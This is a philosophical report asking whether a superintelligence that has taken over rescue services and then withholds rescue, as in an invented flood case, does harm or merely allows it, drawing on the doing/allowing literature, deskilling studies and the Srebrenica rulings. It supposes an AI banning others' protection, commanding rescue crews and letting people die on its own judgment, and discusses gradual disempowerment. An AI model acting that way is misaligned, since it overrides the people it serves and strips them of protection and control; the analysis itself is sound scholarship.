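# Can a superintelligence that has replaced other protectors merely allow harm?

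## The question and the terms it needs

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. A person does harm when they produce it, as when they push someone into a river. A person allows harm when they did not produce it and could have prevented it but didn't, as when they stay on the bank while someone who slipped in drowns. Most people think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

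Philosophers developed the distinction between doing and allowing harm for human beings, who are weak and busy and usually have other people around who might help. It is harder to apply to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence takes over policing, rescue, medicine and disaster relief over some years. It does the work better than the human services that came before it, and these shrink or close. Later it starts to leave some harms unprevented, on the ground that people should run their own lives and cannot do so if a machine removes every danger. A woman dies whom it could have saved. Its defenders say that it did not kill her and only allowed her to die. Are they entitled to say so, when the people who might once have saved her gave up that work because the superintelligence had taken it over?

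In this report, a protector is any person, institution or state that would prevent or limit a harm to others. Displacement occurs when a protector stops protecting because the superintelligence has taken over, forbidden or outdone its work. Replacement protection is the protection that the superintelligence supplies afterwards. The superintelligence holds back when it foresees a harm and could prevent it, but does not. The term "holding back" leaves open whether the superintelligence does the harm or allows it.

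### A defence borrowed from theology

The claim that a powerful and good being "only allowed" something terrible is familiar from arguments about God. If God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, the amount of suffering in the world needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* defines a theodicy as an attempt to reconcile God's goodness with the world's evils by suggesting reasons why God would cause or allow them. Many believers say that God permits evil but does not do it. Kulesa (2023), in *The doing/allowing distinction in the divine context*, points out that theists need this distinction because so much of the literature tries to justify God's *allowing* evil.

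This permission defence makes two separate claims. It classifies the murder as not God's doing, and it gives a reason why God let it happen, which is that preventing it would have destroyed some good. The most popular reason is freedom. Philosophy Now's *Moral Manipulation and the Problem of Evil* presents a version in which God lets people act in ways that cause suffering because stopping them would take away their free choice. That reason fits murder better than it fits natural disasters such as earthquakes. For those, a believer can turn to the "soul-making" theodicy of the philosopher John Hick, who held that people develop courage, patience and generosity by facing danger and loss, and that a life of unbroken pleasure would not give them the chance. Critics answer that children who die young don't get the chance to develop these virtues.

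Richard Swinburne, a long-standing defender of theism, goes further in *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*. He starts from parents and the state, who he thinks have a right to impose suffering on the people they benefit, provided that the suffering does not outweigh the benefits and that there is no other way to achieve a comparable good. "Impose" is stronger than "allow", so if his reason is good enough to justify imposing suffering, the justification hardly depends on classifying the suffering as merely allowed.

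Even philosophers of religion disagree about whether the distinction between doing and allowing evil helps to defend God. Daniel Lim argues in *Doing, allowing, and the problem of evil* (2017) that the leading accounts of the distinction face serious difficulties, that these get worse when God is the agent, and that Kantian considerations better explain the standard cases. He concludes that believers who say God does evil are no worse off than those who say God allows it. Kulesa defends the distinction with a counterfactual account, which is based on what would have happened without the agent.

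Writers on AI have described machines that would need something like it. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. One of them, the "Protector God", is a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that promotes human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a similar design principle in the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. He says a properly built machine would intervene only so far as human autonomy survives, and would sometimes refuse to tie a person's shoelaces. Refusing to tie a shoelace is far less serious than letting someone drown, but any machine built to either description will eventually let some harm happen that it could have stopped. Its defenders can then say, as believers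 say of God, that it merely allowed the harm.

*ASI as the New God* (2024) compares a superintelligence with God in a different way. It says that believers see no conflict between God's benevolence and the disasters God sends to punish whole nations, because these serve the greater good, and that utilitarian reasoning might rationalise a superintelligence's decisions in the same way. This defence doesn't depend on the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, since it would excuse sending a flood as readily as ignoring one. The permission defence, which does depend on that distinction, is more modest and probably more appealing, so the distinction deserves a close look.

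The comparison with God is incomplete, though, because the superintelligence replaced earlier protectors and God, on the traditional picture, did not.

### What the distinction settles

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard uses two cases to illustrate the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In the first, Bob is drowning, and a bystander may let him drown because she could save him only by dying herself. In the second, the bystander is in danger and could save herself only by pushing Bob into the river, which she may not do. Either Bob or the bystander will die in both cases, yet saving her own life justifies letting him die but not killing him. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing is the view that this difference is real and general, so that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

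The important word is "justify". In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) defended the doctrine as a claim about rights. People have a right that others not harm them and, in some circumstances, a right that others help them. The right against harm is stronger because overriding it takes weightier reasons. But how hard a right is to override does not determine how bad it is to violate that right without adequate reason. Quinn illustrated this with break-ins, an example that Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh retell in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. A householder has a right that neither the police nor ordinary citizens enter her home without permission, and her right against the police is easier to override. Yet police who break in without justification act at least as badly as a private burglar would, and perhaps worse.

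A superintelligence would need less justification for allowing harm than for doing harm, but it would still need adequate justification. If it let someone drown for no good reason, that could be as grave a wrong as drowning her.

Classifying conduct as doing or allowing harm also doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Most people accept killing in self-defence, even though it is a case of doing harm. Parents who don't feed their children allow harm, but nobody judges them less harshly for that reason. If "doing" meant "the worse thing", the doctrine would be true by definition and tell us nothing.

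### Four things people confuse with it

Whether an agent does harm or merely allows it is a separate question from whether the agent intends it. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed him, though she meant no harm. A man who watches a child drown because he stands to inherit the child's fortune intends the death but only allows it. We therefore can't tell from a superintelligence's benevolence whether it has done harm or allowed it.

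How easily an agent can prevent a harm is a separate question from whether the agent does or allows it. Refraining from killing is usually easier than rescuing, but not always. Throwing a life preserver takes little effort, and refraining from killing can be hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person whose brakes have failed and who must cling to a tree to stop her light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian. For a superintelligence, nearly every rescue would be easy. That makes a failure to rescue harder to excuse, but it does not make the failure a case of doing harm.

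The distinction between doing and allowing harm can be confused with a difference in probability, and this confusion bears directly on the theological defence. People discussing the problem of evil sometimes say that God didn't make a murder occur but "just allowed it to occur." Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh think the best reading of this remark is that to "make" the murder occur would be to raise its probability to 1, while to "allow" it is to raise the probability from 0 to something short of 1, as a creator might by giving people the freedom to kill. That difference matters morally, but it isn't the difference between doing and allowing harm. A poisoner whose small doses leave her victim a 20% chance of survival still kills him if he dies. The only person able to water a plant merely allows its death by letting it dry out, even though the death is then certain. A superintelligence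 might forecast deaths with great accuracy, but its degree of certainty would not determine whether it caused them or merely allowed them.

The distinction between action and inaction is the hardest to separate from the distinction between doing and allowing, and philosophers disagree about whether to separate them at all. Philippa Foot, whose work began the modern debate in 1967, thought they differ. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and it would be strange to say that he only allowed it to be spoiled. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a donor phones her attorney to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. She has acted, yet she seems to let the child die. Quinn, by contrast, based his account on action and inaction, with an amendment for special cases.

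The dispute matters a good deal for a superintelligence, whose conduct would include many actions and many failures to act. Its inaction during a disaster would not by itself show that it allowed the deaths, and an order it gave years earlier to close a rescue station would not by itself show that it did harm, even though giving it was an action. Enabling harm means removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm already under way, and whether this counts as doing or allowing harm is part of the dispute.

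### Rachels's bathtub

Some philosophers deny that the distinction has any moral weight. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels attacked the medical doctrine that doctors may sometimes let a patient die but may never kill one. He held that the distinction between killing and letting die "itself has no moral importance", and he argued for this with two cases. Smith will inherit a fortune if his young cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones could easily lift him out, but he stands and watches him drown. Rachels reasoned that if killing were worse in itself than letting die, Smith should seem worse than Jones, and he doesn't.

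Quinn's point about justification supplies a reply. The doctrine concerns how strong a reason must be to justify a harm, and greed justifies neither Smith's conduct nor Jones's, so a defender of the doctrine can agree that both behave monstrously. Cases where the agent has a decent reason support this reply. Woollard gives a pair of them in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. In the first, a mountain rescuer is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. The two will die if she stops for him, and she is permitted to drive on. In the second, the boulder blocks the road, and she can get through in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. It seems that she is not permitted to do this, although the same number of people live and die in both cases.

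Rachels's cases show that the moral difference between doing harm and allowing it can disappear when the motive is vile. The superintelligence is assumed to have a good motive, so the cases don't show that the difference disappears for it.

Woollard accepts that examples like these show only that people treat the distinction as important, not that it is important. She grants the force of the suspicion that it amounts to a fetish about "clean hands" while lives are at stake, and answers that the doctrine needs a deeper justification, which she thinks can be found. Without the doctrine, she argues, morality would become either far more demanding than most people believe, because letting strangers die would need the kind of excuse that killing them needs, or far more permissive, because killing would need no more excuse than letting die. Anyone who accepts Rachels's conclusion can go straight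 to the superintelligence's reasons, but everyone else first needs to settle what to call its conduct, because that determines how good the reasons have to be.

### The flood case

An invented example with fixed numbers makes the arguments easier to check. A region floods from time to time, and each flood puts 1,000 people in danger. Human rescue services used to save 900 of them, and the other 100 died. The superintelligence then replaced those services and saved everyone in the next ten floods. In the eleventh, it holds back so that people can run their own lives. The remaining local rescue capacity saves 300 people, and the other 700 die.

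| | In danger | Saved | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flood under the old services | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Each of the next ten floods, under the superintelligence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The eleventh flood | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The superintelligence did not cause the rain, but it foresaw the flood and could have saved all 1,000 people, as it had ten times before. If it had been new to the region and a working rescue service had already been responding to the flood, most people would readily say that it allowed any deaths it did not prevent. They might blame it severely, but they would not say it killed anyone.

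The superintelligence, however, replaced the services that used to save 900 people, and what remains of those services now saves only 300. It also did the rescuing itself for ten floods, so it may bear assumed responsibility, a duty to protect that arises from taking on the task or taking control of the person or the danger. Its reason for restraint is that people should run their own lives. That reason might be strong enough to justify allowing 700 deaths but not nearly strong enough to justify causing them.

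Someone answerable for a harm owes the victim a justification and, if there is none, repair. The question is whether a superintelligence that has displaced the other protectors and then holds back can still say it merely allowed the 700 to die. If it can, it can ask their families to judge its reasons by the lower standard that applies to allowing harm.

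## Who was displaced, and what they would have done

To judge the superintelligence in the flood case, we need to know how the region's rescue capacity fell from 900 people to 300, and how many people the old rescuers would have saved in the eleventh flood if they had still been working.

### Five ways to lose a protector

The simplest way to displace protectors is to ban them. The superintelligence forbids private boats on floodwater because amateurs get in the way, and the fishermen who used to pull their neighbours off roofs stay ashore. It can also take control of protectors. The rescue crews keep their jobs and boats but now take instructions from the superintelligence, so when it holds back, they do too, and there is no rescue service during the flood even though nobody closed one.

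A protector may instead lose its funding or staff because the superintelligence does the work better. After a few floods without a death, the regional council can hardly defend the budget of a rescue service that used to fail to save 100 people in each flood, and young people train for other jobs. Or the service may survive but lose its skills, because its crews have not carried out a real rescue in the last ten floods.

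A protector can stand down, over years or within minutes, because a stronger one has arrived. For example, helicopter pilots from a neighbouring region might turn back when they see the superintelligence's craft heading for the same village. Similarly, in the English case of *Tindall*, a motorist stopped warning other drivers about ice once the police were there.

These routes differ in how large a part the superintelligence plays and in how easily they can be reversed. The superintelligence imposes a ban itself and can lift it in a day. When a council cuts a budget, people make the decision, for reasons that look good at the time, and rebuilding the service may take a decade. A real takeover would probably mix all five routes, so anyone explaining the eleventh flood would have to work out how much capacity was lost through each.

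### Whether skills lapse

Researchers have measured the loss of skill in hospitals, though not in floods. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. From then on, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI. The Hospitalist reports a total of 2,177 colonoscopies, 734 of them with AI. The researchers compared only the 1,443 done without it, to see whether doctors had become worse at unaided examinations after they began using AI for some patients.

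*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which the adenoma detection rate of 19 experienced endoscopists fell after AI was introduced. This rate, the study's main measure, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

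The review calls this an early signal. The study compared two periods in a single country, and the change could reflect the season or a different mix of patients. According to experts cited in The Decoder, the study also covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors. Budzyń and colleagues were cautious too, writing in the conclusion quoted by HMP Global Learning Network that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in examinations without it.

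A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in an examination. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed the same.

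The trial also has weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and polyp size is a rougher measure than confirmed adenomas. But for the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though not a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, but they warn that doctors may simply have improved with time.

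The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The lapse might disappear once people get used to working alone again. If so, the Polish study is the closer match to the eleventh flood, when crews must work without a machine they have come to count on and don't have months to readjust.

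Neither study tested what happens to people who stop doing the work altogether, since the doctors kept examining patients throughout. Judging from ordinary experience, rescue crews who sat out ten floods would presumably lose more skill, but these trials don't establish that.

### Gradual disempowerment

Most displacement would probably happen without a ban. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize it. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human work. A government needs people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. Once machines do such work better, organisations that keep using humans lose out to those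 that don't, and governments have less reason to look after people they no longer need.

Part of the argument fits rescue services closely. When people expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in human ability to do it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Human skill then declines before the machines are ready, which makes the switch to machines more necessary. They also expect the early results to look good. A state run largely by AI might have less crime and better public services while its citizens lose any real means of changing its course. A region that has come through ten floods without a death would look much like that state.

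*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to armed forces, whose leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper machines should replace human operators. Refusing such machines may look irresponsible. The council with the rescue budget is in the same position. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which people lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before having to compete with AI on its own.

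Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. In their scenario, he says, every feedback loop makes the problem worse and none holds it back, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and thinks this could stall or reverse the process. This is a good objection to treating the scenario as a forecast, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken resistance. Jedlička's objection also concerns how likely displacement is, while the question about the eleventh flood arises only if displacement has already happened.

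His objection does bear on whether displacement can be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that decisions to hand things over to machines can each be reasonable but together weaken the institutions through which people could object or change course. It counts the resulting loss of influence as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it. For the flooded region, that means asking whether its people could rebuild a rescue service if they wanted one, and how many floods they would have to get through first.

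The superintelligence's defenders could use this to argue that nobody took anything from anyone, because thousands of people made sensible decisions to rely on something better. That may be true of the budget cuts, though it would not be true of a ban on boats. Either way, the people in the eleventh flood had fewer rescuers than they would otherwise have had.

### Choosing a baseline

How many fewer depends on the baseline, the course of events we compare with what happened. The baseline could be the world before the takeover, the world as it would be now if the old services had continued, or the world as it stands, with the old services already gone.

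In the flood case, it makes no difference whether we compare the outcome with the world before the takeover or with a world where the old services continued, because the example assumes that those services would have stayed as good as they were. On either comparison, 600 of the 700 deaths in the eleventh flood were due to lost protection, and the other 100 would have happened anyway.

In practice, the two baselines would diverge. If the old services had been improving and would have saved 950 people by now, the lost protection accounts for 650 deaths. If they had been declining for reasons unrelated to the superintelligence and would have saved only 700, the lost protection accounts for 400. The continuing-services baseline is harder to estimate but better, because the record from before the takeover matters only as evidence of what the old services would be doing today.

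The world as it stands is a slippery baseline, because it can include the superintelligence's help or leave it out.

| Compared with | Deaths in the eleventh flood on that baseline | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The world before the takeover | 100 | 600 |
| The old services, had they continued unchanged | 100 | 600 |
| The world as it stands, if the superintelligence does nothing | 700 | 0 |
| The world as it stands, if it rescues people as usual | 0 | 700 |

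A defender will prefer the row with no extra deaths, because the region has a rescue capacity of 300, the superintelligence did not add to it, and nobody ended up worse off than if it had been absent that day. But this baseline already includes the displacement. It treats the shortage of rescuers as natural, when the superintelligence partly caused it by taking over. By this reasoning, the more thoroughly a protector displaced its rivals, the less its later absence could make anyone worse off.

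The row with 700 extra deaths measures what people lost compared with the help they had come to expect. Whether they were entitled to expect it depends on whether the superintelligence had a duty to continue, which arithmetic can't show. The figure of 600 doesn't depend on that duty.

However, nobody could list the 600. If the old services would also have rescued everyone the remaining crews rescued, they would have saved 600 of the 700 who died. Without knowing more about a particular victim, we can say only that she had a six in seven chance, about 86%, of being among those 600.

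### Whether the gains cancel the loss

Over eleven floods, the old services would have lost 1,100 people, 1,000 of them in the first ten. Under the superintelligence, no one died in the first ten floods, but 700 people died in the eleventh, 600 more than the old services would have lost in that flood. Its defenders may say that the region has no complaint, because 400 fewer people have died overall.

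The total is relevant to whether the takeover was a good idea, but it is a weak answer to the families of the 600, because the 1,000 rescues did not require the 600 deaths. A gain can excuse a loss when the gain was impossible without it, as when a vaccine that protects millions harms a few. Here the superintelligence could have saved everyone in the first ten floods and everyone in the eleventh too, but it chose not to save the 600.

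The gains and losses also fell largely on different people. Some of those who drowned in the eleventh flood may have been rescued in the third, and so gained extra years from the arrangement. But saving a swimmer last summer doesn't entitle a lifeguard to let her drown this summer.

A better version of the defence is based on the risk each person faced beforehand. Averaged over the eleven floods, a person in danger had a 10% chance of dying under the old services and about a 6.4% chance under the superintelligence, so everyone might have had reason to accept the change in advance. That argument depends on whether the superintelligence imposed the risk fairly, which is partly a question about its right to rule. It also depends on how many floods are counted. If the superintelligence holds back in a twelfth flood with the same result, 1,400 people will have died under it, compared with 1,200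 who would have died under the old services, whereas after eleven floods its total was 400 lower than theirs.

### Why a counterfactual cannot sort doing from allowing

So far, this report has used the comparison with what would otherwise have happened only to measure a loss. Some philosophers also want to use it to decide whether an agent did a harm or allowed it. Kulesa's defence of God uses an account of this general kind. In the simplest version of the test, an agent does a harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed, and merely allows it otherwise. This gives the right answer when someone holds a person's head under water, which is doing harm, and when someone fails to rescue a swimmer, which is allowing it. In the flood case, the test would count 600 deaths as harm the superintelligence did and 100 as harm it allowed.

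Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show the test going wrong in opposite directions. In Shelly Kagan's example, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, who is now king, for food. The king refuses, and the younger brother starves. If the king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test implies that the king killed him, when he plainly only let him die. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer called Franz tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test therefore implies that Franz merely allowed the death, although he obviously killed the victim.

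The king's case is close to the superintelligence's. He occupies the place in which his brother would have been safe, and then he refuses to help. If that isn't killing, then the fact that 600 people would have lived if the superintelligence had never existed doesn't show that it killed them. The cases differ in that the king took nothing from his brother and was simply born first, whereas the superintelligence may have ordered the boats off the water. But this difference doesn't affect the test's result, which depends only on whether the victim would have lived if the agent had never existed.

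Franz and Hans undermine a defence that the superintelligence might use. Suppose a rival AI had been about to put the same rescue services out of business. The old services would then have been gone by the eleventh flood anyway, so none of the loss would trace to this superintelligence. But if banning the boats was doing harm, it doesn't become allowing harm because a rival was waiting to issue the same ban.

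Narrower tests have problems too. Alan Donagan proposed asking what would have happened if the agent had not intervened at the relevant moment, perhaps because she was asleep. For the superintelligence, the answer depends on which moment is relevant. If it had been asleep during the eleventh flood, the same 700 people would have died, so it allowed their deaths. But if it had been asleep on the day it banned the boats, some of them would have lived, so it did harm. Jonathan Bennett objected to Donagan's test with the case of Henry, whose arm is about to jerk in a spasm and hit an alarm button. Henry holds it still. Without his effort the alarm would have sounded, so on Donagan's test he actively kept it silent, though he seems merely to have refrained from setting it off. Asking instead what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently removes the distinction, as Kagan noted,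 because every failure to rescue then counts as doing harm.

Bennett also explained why "it would have happened without me" is a tempting but weak defense. A death has nothing to do with my choices if I don't exist or can't act, but if I am there and could have prevented it, the death follows from how I chose to act, even if the outcome is the same.

The baseline therefore measures how much people lost. Whether the superintelligence inflicted or allowed that loss depends on how it displaced the old services and what it did afterwards.

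### The Srebrenica rulings

Courts sometimes have to estimate what would have happened to people whom a protector failed. Dutch courts had to do this in the litigation over Srebrenica, where people had first given up their own means of defence. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) recounted that in March 1993 the commander of the UN force in Bosnia told a crowd in the besieged town that they were under UN protection and that he would not forsake them. The following month, the opposing armies agreed that all weapons in the town should go to the UN force, and in May they extended the agreement to the surrounding enclave. A Dutch battalion known as Dutchbat took over there in March 1994.

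Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica on 11 July 1995, and about 25,000 refugees fled to the Dutch base. Some got inside the compound and others stayed next to it. During the evacuation over the next two days, the Bosnian Serbs separated the men from their families and murdered them. Around 8,000 Muslim men and boys died at Srebrenica in all.

Survivors first tried to sue the UN, but in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that it was immune. In 2013, in separate cases, the court ruled that the Dutch state had acted wrongfully by sending particular men away from the compound. Amnesty International's *Netherlands*, a statement on that ruling, says there were three men and that this was the first time a government had been held responsible for the conduct of its peacekeepers under a UN mandate.

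Relatives and the foundation Mothers of Srebrenica brought the larger case, which went through three courts. In 2014 the District Court in The Hague held the state liable for Dutchbat's part in the deportation of men whom the Bosnian Serbs took away and killed on the afternoon of 13 July. In 2017 the Court of Appeal found that Dutchbat had acted wrongfully in two ways. It had led refugees to the buses in groups, through a passage its soldiers helped form, which made it easier for the Bosnian Serbs to pick out the men. It had also failed to give the men inside the compound the choice of staying. The appeal judges estimated that those men would have had a 30% chance of escaping if they had stayed.

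In 2019 the Supreme Court upheld only the finding about the men inside the compound. There were about 350 of them, and the Bosnian Serbs did not know they were there. The court found that Dutchbat acted wrongly by not warning them and offering them the choice of staying, when its command already knew that men who left were at real risk of abuse and execution. Newspaper accounts can suggest a more active wrong than the one the court found. Dawn's *Dutch state accepts partial liability for Srebrenica deaths*, for instance, refers to men "expelled from a UN base".

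The Supreme Court of the Netherlands also replaced the 30% with its own estimate. It reasoned that the Bosnian Serbs would almost certainly have found the men and could have cut off supplies or threatened an attack that Dutchbat was too weak to resist. Dutchbat had received hardly any air support before. But the Bosnian Serbs might have hesitated to attack UN troops openly, and diplomatic pressure might have worked in time. The court put the men's chance of survival at 10% and limited the state's liability to 10% of the damage their relatives had suffered. It ordered no payment, because the individual claimants were not relatives of these men and the foundation could not claim money on its own account. The Dutch government accepted the ruling.

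The court decided that Dutchbat had not acted wrongfully by continuing to help evacuate the people outside the compound. It reasoned that the Bosnian Serbs would have taken the men anyway, and that the soldiers' presence kept women, children and elderly people from being crushed. The court was applying a duty to take reasonable measures against a known risk, and it found that stopping would not have reduced the risk to these men. It did not say that anyone may join in a killing that others would carry out without him, which is the question in the case of Franz and Hans.

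The 10% measures a loss in the same way that the baseline does in the flood case. Nobody can know which of the 350 men would have survived, so every family can claim a tenth of its damage. The figure doesn't mean that Dutchbat killed 35 of them. By the same method, each of the 700 families in the eleventh flood could claim six-sevenths of its damage, which adds up to the equivalent of 600 deaths. Two courts judging the same events arrived at 30% and 10%, which suggests that such figures will be much less certain for real events than in an invented example.

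The Dutch court found that Dutchbat had wronged the men by not offering them a choice on 13 July, so it asked what would have happened if Dutchbat had offered one. It did not ask how they would have fared if the enclave had kept its weapons and never relied on the UN. The right comparison in the flood case also depends on which act was wrong. If the superintelligence did wrong by displacing the old services, the comparison is with those services still at work, and 600 deaths count. If it did wrong by holding back when the water rose, the comparison is with the rescue it could have carried out that day, and all 700 count.

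## Removing protection that others provided

The superintelligence had displaced the people who used to carry out rescues before it held back in the eleventh flood. If it did harm by displacing them, its defenders can't say that it merely allowed the 600 extra deaths, however they describe its conduct during the flood. Philosophers have long argued over a simpler version of the problem, using examples with nets, respirators and runaway carts. They ask whether someone who removes a barrier does the harm that the barrier would have stopped or merely allows it.

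### Foot's four relations

Foot observed that we think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, quotes Foot's example of coroners, who identify such a sequence when they find what someone died of. In Foot's account, whether an agent does or allows harm depends on the agent's relation to that sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four possible relations.

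An agent initiates a harmful sequence by starting it, as when she pushes a boulder down a slope towards someone. She sustains it by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She enables it by removing a barrier that would have stopped it, and she forbears to prevent it when she could stop it but doesn't. Foot counted initiating and sustaining as doing harm, and enabling and forbearing to prevent as allowing it.

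In the flood case, rain raises the water and people drown, and the superintelligence didn't start that sequence. When it banned private boats, it removed a barrier to the deaths, which is enabling. When it kept its craft at home years later, in the eleventh flood, it forbore to prevent them. Both count as allowing, which is the best result its defenders could hope for.

The ban could have enabled a sequence that hadn't begun, if Woollard is right that the timing is irrelevant. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* argues that the sequence only has to be "appropriately independent" of what the agent does. Woollard is answering a case that Quinn used against Foot, in which a man usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it goes out. One day the man rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. The man seems to allow the death, yet it is odd to say that the neighbour was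 already in danger when he left. The eleventh flood was appropriately independent of the ban, because the rain would have fallen whether or not anyone was allowed to keep a boat.

Woollard admits that Foot never explained this kind of independence. Foot also didn't explain how to tell enabling from sustaining, and displacement is close to the boundary between them. A boat would have pulled a woman out of the water, but the ban kept it from coming. We could say that the ban enabled her drowning by removing an obstacle to it, or that it sustained the drowning when it would otherwise have stopped. Foot's account excuses the superintelligence only under the first description.

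### Four removals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such examples "safety net" cases, after one devised by the philosopher Jeff McMahan. In Burning Building (Enemy), a person leaps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter has put a self-standing net below and gone to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy takes the net away, and the jumper dies.

In Impoverished Village, another of McMahan's cases, you have given your accountant full power over your money. Through a misunderstanding, he is preparing to donate a tenth of your income to a distant village, where the money would keep people alive. You phone and tell him not to. In Hospital, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it, so she unplugs the first patient to save the five. In Gallows, an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck, and someone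 pulls the lever.

Each agent acts, and each removes something that was keeping someone alive or would soon have done so. But you and the doctor seem only to allow deaths, while the enemy and the person at the gallows seem to kill. We can't explain this difference by saying that killing never works by removing a barrier. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing something that was holding the mechanism back.

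Banning the fishermen's boats looks most like the enemy's act, because in both cases the agent removes protection that somebody else supplied. But the enemy wants the jumper dead, while the superintelligence wants people to be safe, and accounts of removal differ on whether this difference in motive matters.

### Always doing or always allowing

Quinn and Bennett counted every removal of a barrier as doing harm. Quinn held that an agent does harm when her most direct contribution to it is an action. Bennett held, roughly, that she does harm when most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it. Banning boats is an action, and most of the other things the superintelligence could have done would have left the boats on the water, so the ban counts as doing harm on either view. Bennett's classification matters little in practice, though, because he thought the distinction between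 doing and allowing had no moral importance in itself.

Quinn counted one contribution to a harm as more direct than another when the other helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first. The mountain rescuer who drives on to the hospital performs an action, but her driving explains Charlie's death only because it explains why she didn't free him. The superintelligence's ban on boats explains why nobody else came in the eleventh flood, but it doesn't explain why the superintelligence stayed away, so the ban remains a contribution in its own right. A defender would therefore misread the test by arguing that the superintelligence's most direct contribution was its failure to rescue anyone, which is an inaction.

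If every removal of protection counts as doing harm, then you kill someone when you phone your accountant to cancel a donation that would have saved their life. Quinn said that some withdrawals of aid might need special amendments to his account, but he never supplied them. His test is also too broad when we apply it to displacement. Rescuing people is an action, and if a superintelligence does it so well that the council closes its own rescue service, the closure traces back to that action. Taken literally, the test might then classify ten years of excellent rescue work as part of a killing.

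Samuel Rickless, by contrast, agrees with Foot that removing a barrier is a way of allowing harm. He classifies Gallows, one of the two awkward cases, as initiating a harmful sequence, because no threat was under way until someone pulled the lever. In the other, Burning Building (Enemy), he thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. In another of McMahan's versions, the firefighter moves the net to catch other people who have jumped, and seems merely to allow the first jumper's death. Rickless thinks the same would be true of a passer-by who moved it for that reason.

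Rickless's explanation suits a benevolent superintelligence, which cleared the boats off the water so that it could rescue more people, much as the passer-by moves the net. Woollard tests the explanation with two cases in which the motive is the same. A man needs a safety net to save his wife Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard judges that if he takes his own net from under a falling stranger, he allows the stranger's death and may do so, but if he takes the stranger's own net, he kills the stranger and may not. Malice can't explain the difference, because he is trying to save Violet both times. This seems to me a strong reply to Rickless, although it works only for readers who share Woollard's judgement of the two cases.

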